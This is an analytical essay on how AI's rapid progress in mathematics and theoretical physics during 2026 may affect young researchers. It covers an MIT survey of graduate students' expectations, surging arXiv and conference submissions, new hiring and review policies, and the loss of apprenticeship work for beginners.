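If AI is displacing theorists from jobs, universities should be offering fewer posts and PhD places in mathematics and theoretical physics. It is too early to see this in hiring and admissions figures, because universities mostly hire and admit once a year. Students who began a PhD in September 2026 had generally accepted their places by the spring, before an AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, and people applying this autumn won't start until 2027. The evidence so far is mostly about what young scientists expect and how much researchers publish.

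### What young mathematicians expect

The best evidence about expectations comes from mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, report a survey in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned a small questionnaire to support a letter to their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous answers, all from graduate students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026). Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October.

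The survey measures expectations, so it can't show that anyone has lost a job. Respondents reported only whether the chance had gone up or down, so a student who went from 80% sure of staying to 75% counts the same as one who has decided to leave.

Respondents also chose whether to answer, so the true share losing confidence could be well below 70%. Suppose 2,000 people saw the link and half of them were losing confidence. If 20% of that half answered and 8% of the others did, 71% of the answers (200 of 280) would come from people losing confidence. But pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly eight to one, which is hard to explain by self-selection alone.

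Many respondents doubt that there will be jobs for them. Romero reports that 76% expect it to become harder to get a tenured (permanent) post and 7% expect it to become easier. In *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, one respondent says a university manager might compare $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. That comparison leaves out the teaching many postdocs do. The article suggests that demand for teaching may protect young mathematicians for a few more years.

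Mathematicians might leave the field if AI takes over discovery, even if universities cut no posts. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that younger ones could specialise in "proof digestion", working out what a machine's proof says and explaining it to others. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do mathematics if that were all that remained of research. Some doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of people to do it for long, or that the work would stay with humans.

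The answers also describe a loss of trust. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had been stuck on for months, and they all agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work at conferences, or leave the usual suggestions for future research out of their papers. Supervisors sometimes tell students who bring them questions to ask AI. These are individual stories, but secrecy would be especially harmful in mathematics because newcomers learn much of what they need by asking, as Thurston found at Berkeley.

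### More papers, but not only in theory

Physicists post most of their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before journals review them. Its high-energy theory section, hep-th, includes string theory and quantum gravity. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that hep-th received about 30% more papers in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. A second Huxiu article, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports that the yearly increase had not exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years.

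Woit (2026) made his own count in *HEP-TH and AI*, a post on his blog at Columbia University. The summer's total was about a third higher than in earlier years, and August's was 49% higher than the previous August's.

These counts are easy to get wrong. In February Woit searched by the date of each paper's latest revision and thought that December submissions had jumped from 780 in 2024 to 1,192 in 2025. That search counts a 2024 paper revised in December 2025 as a December 2025 paper, so recent months always look busier than they were. *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (Chang, 2026) repeated the search with the original submission dates, which Woit's later counts also use. The newsletter paulgp gives the same warning about dates in its analysis of economics papers on arXiv. By contrast, it finds that those papers grew by 19% a year from 2024 to 2026, only a little faster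 than the 14% of the two years before.

The additional physics papers may not contain much new physics. Woit looked quickly through August's submissions and thought they were, if anything, less interesting than before, in dramatic contrast to mathematics. Few openly depended on AI-generated results. Emil Martinec, a theorist who commented on the post, found Claude very useful for numerical work but said, half-jokingly, that it makes mistakes ten times as fast as he does. He expects more derivative and possibly misguided papers.

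The growth extends beyond theory. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that submissions to arXiv as a whole have doubled in two years, or about 41% a year, which is faster than the growth in hep-th. The server received about 40,400 papers in September 2026, and its AI section has grown about sixfold in two years, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 028*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and research. On 1 October arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

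Journals have the same problem. ScholarOne handles submissions for journals in many fields. Dahl (2026), who runs it, reports 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before.

AI can help write up an experiment as easily as a calculation, so these figures mostly show that writing papers now takes less work. They are weak evidence of who is losing a role, but they do mean that each paper gets less attention. If a field produces 30% more papers and its members read as much as before, the average paper gets about 23% less of their time.

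Theoretical computer scientists have gone furthest in changing their rules. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. For the 2027 conference, each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

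In November the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 entries, about twice the 800 or so that the previous two editions drew. A public list should put off people who would be embarrassed by a weak paper, so the number might have been even higher without the new rules.

### Judging and hiring people

An increase in the number of papers could affect jobs because hiring committees judge candidates by their papers. According to ifeng, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that being the first to prove a theorem was still the main test for appointments and promotions until the end of August. A proof is much weaker evidence of a candidate's ability if an AI could have found it in an afternoon.

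In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes one response. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove most of the reward for producing papers in bulk, and it treats work from before July 2026 as better evidence of what a person can do alone. It would put people who are just starting at a disadvantage, since they have no earlier work.

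In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that their profession should rely less on papers. They want it to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to judge people through talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work.

Interviews would be harder to fake than papers, but they would take a lot of time. If 400 people applied for a post and three committee members talked to each for half an hour, the interviews would take 600 hours of the members' time, or 15 full working weeks for one person. Committees would still need a quick way to draw up a shortlist. If they trusted papers less, they would probably rely more on letters of recommendation, which help people who already have a well-known supervisor.

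Some decisions about training have already changed. Suvrat Raju, who collected the 50 unpublished problems, nearly all of which GPT-6 Astra solved, isn't taking new PhD students for now, Huxiu reports. The loss of places is small, since the decision covers only his own group, and he can reverse it. His institute hasn't dismissed anyone as a result.

Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians are in a better position than people in many other intellectual professions. Universities change slowly, and students will probably still want human teachers. A noticeable share of mathematics posts also depends on gifts made specifically for academic mathematics, which universities generally can't spend on anything else. This supports the point 4gravitons made about physics, that money for hiring people doesn't automatically become money for AI. The gifts protect existing posts better than temporary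 ones, though, and young mathematicians need temporary posts first.

They also expect mathematicians who leave universities to go on finding good jobs, as they have in the past. There is some evidence against this. DeBardeleben cites payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen further and further behind, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The gap is widest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, but the researchers behind the data don't claim that AI caused it. The exposure scores for scientists come from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and that title is another reason for caution about attributing the decline to AI.

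If universities follow the pattern in the payroll data, AI would first lead them to advertise fewer PhD places and postdoc posts, without necessarily laying off professors.

### AI or budget cuts?

A fall in the number of posts wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. In early 2025, the University of Pittsburgh temporarily paused PhD admissions and UMass Chan Medical School withdrew offers to biomedical students because both were worried about losing federal research money.

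Budget cuts like these tend to hit laboratory fields hardest, because a biology student's salary often comes from a supervisor's grant, while a mathematics student is more likely to earn it by teaching. They could therefore hide an effect of AI that falls mainly on theory.

Cuts to research grants can hide AI's effect on scientists' jobs. Suppose a country cuts its grants, and advertised posts fall by 12% in mathematics and 15% in cell biology. The cuts could make it look as if AI had spared mathematics. Suppose that in another country, where grants stay steady, posts fall by 10% in mathematics and 1% in cell biology. This comparison is more useful because it suggests that something other than the budget reduced mathematics posts by nine percentage points more than biology posts. AI would be the obvious explanation, though a fall in student numbers might have the same effect.

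The weak-link model predicts that experimenters will become more valuable as AI speeds up theory, but the evidence from laboratories is only indirect. Structural biologists kept measuring structures after AlphaFold, and studies of automated laboratories give counts of mixtures and samples but not of technicians. Technicians who spend most of the day moving liquids between plates are the obvious ones for robots to replace, but Ginkgo's robots still needed people to prepare ingredients and load the machines. A laboratory that runs many more experiments could therefore need as many technicians as before, doing different jobs.

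Young biologists may also feel differently from young mathematicians, but the evidence on that is older. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) draws on conversations held in 2025 with more than 60 early-career researchers in six countries and many subjects, who were chosen because they were easy to reach. Sending the MIT questionnaire to biology and experimental physics departments would be a simple way to find out whether theorists are more worried than other young scientists or whether most now feel the same.

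### How beginners learn

Even if AI eliminates no jobs, it could take over the work that turns beginners into experts. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how a senior scientist asks a junior colleague to run simulations and interpret the results, which teaches the junior scientist the methods and some judgement. Huxiu calls calculation a rite of passage through which theoretical physicists develop their intuition.

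For theorists, these are the tasks AI does best, as its results on Raju's problems showed. Judgement is still necessary when AI does the calculating. Even Schwartz needed hours to confirm that Claude had used the wrong formula, and a student who had never derived such a formula would have had little reason to suspect the error.

Students used to learn by doing work their supervisors needed anyway. A student would spend weeks on a calculation that gave the supervisor an answer and taught the student which approximations fail. Now that supervisors can get the answer without the student, somebody has to pay for the training separately. Individual professors have little reason to, since most of their students go on to work elsewhere, but every field needs a new generation of people who can tell when a result is wrong.

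The table gives some routine jobs and what a beginner typically learns from them.

| Routine job | What a beginner learns | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a known calculation to a new case | Which steps depend on the details, and what a wrong answer looks like | AI, for a few dollars |
| Searching for an earlier result | Whose work to trust, and what specialists take for granted | Mostly AI |
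| Cleaning up data from an instrument | How the instrument goes wrong | AI, if somebody checks it |
| Moving liquids between plates | Which liquids are hard to measure out | Robots, in some laboratories |
| Feeding cells and looking at them daily | What healthy cells look like | Mostly people |

Experimental fields have kept more of their apprenticeship because people still do most bench work by hand, but automation may change what beginners learn there too. The graduate student who fixes A-Lab's jams remotely is learning how robots fail, and may learn less about how a badly mixed powder behaves. DeBardeleben argues that scientists learn to recognise a surprising result through repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and messy data. If agents and robots handle all the failures, the scientist in charge may not know what a normal failure looks like.

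DeBardeleben mentions a possible remedy that Richard Mitchell takes from aviation and nuclear control rooms. An organisation can put "manual gates" into an automated process, steps that people must do themselves so that they keep the skill. A physics department could require every student to do one long calculation by hand before using AI on the next. A laboratory could have its students run some samples without the robots every month. Both exercises take time, and students competing for jobs against people who skip them may resent them, so departments would probably have to adopt such rules together.

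AI can also teach. Chethan Krishnan, another physicist who commented on Woit's post, said it had made it much easier to enter subfields where he wasn't an expert. A commenter called Moshe agreed that people no longer need to become insiders before they start exploring a subject. The best reason for caution came from an anonymous commenter, who said ChatGPT's explanations seemed uninsightful on subjects they understood well but knowledgeable on subjects they didn't. Beginners nearly always lack the understanding to judge what AI tells them, as the novices in the Active Site trial did when they chose the wrong pieces of DNA.

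### Who gains and who loses

Optimists hope that small departments will be able to attempt problems that once needed a large group, and that scientists will spend less of their lives on tedious work. Krishnan used to convince himself that ideas too far from what he knew weren't worth pursuing, and he does that less now. Moshe thinks physicists should write papers to show true understanding rather than technical achievement, because technical skill is becoming easier to come by.

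Pessimists think there may not be enough young people left to do this work. In September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," he told them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The angry audience interrupted him with questions on every slide. Romero worries that each person who leaves makes it harder for others to stay, because a field needs teachers and colleagues to keep its traditions alive. He grants that students' feelings are changing by the week and may improve.

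The optimists and the pessimists may both be right, but about different people. Moshe says that people who, like him, are "out of the rat race" have the chance to improve quality. A scientist with a permanent post and 20 years of experience can use AI to do more, and can often tell when it is wrong. A student has neither the security nor the experience, and has to compete with everyone else using the same tools. More than half of the MIT survey's respondents who use AI for research dislike doing so, yet ifeng reports that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. The pessimists have the better evidence about people now entering mathematics, but it concerns morale and not yet jobs.

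Money to help mathematicians has started to arrive, but little of it pays for jobs. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will fund workshops, the checking of AI-assisted results and the development of standards, and give researchers access to models. A mathematician commenting on Terence Tao's blog pointed out that the whole sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. The German Mathematical Society has asked the profession to create new conditions for its youngest researchers, who face the most pressure from the way it judges people. Longer contracts would be one way to do that, since a five-year post would give a mathematician time to learn something slowly.
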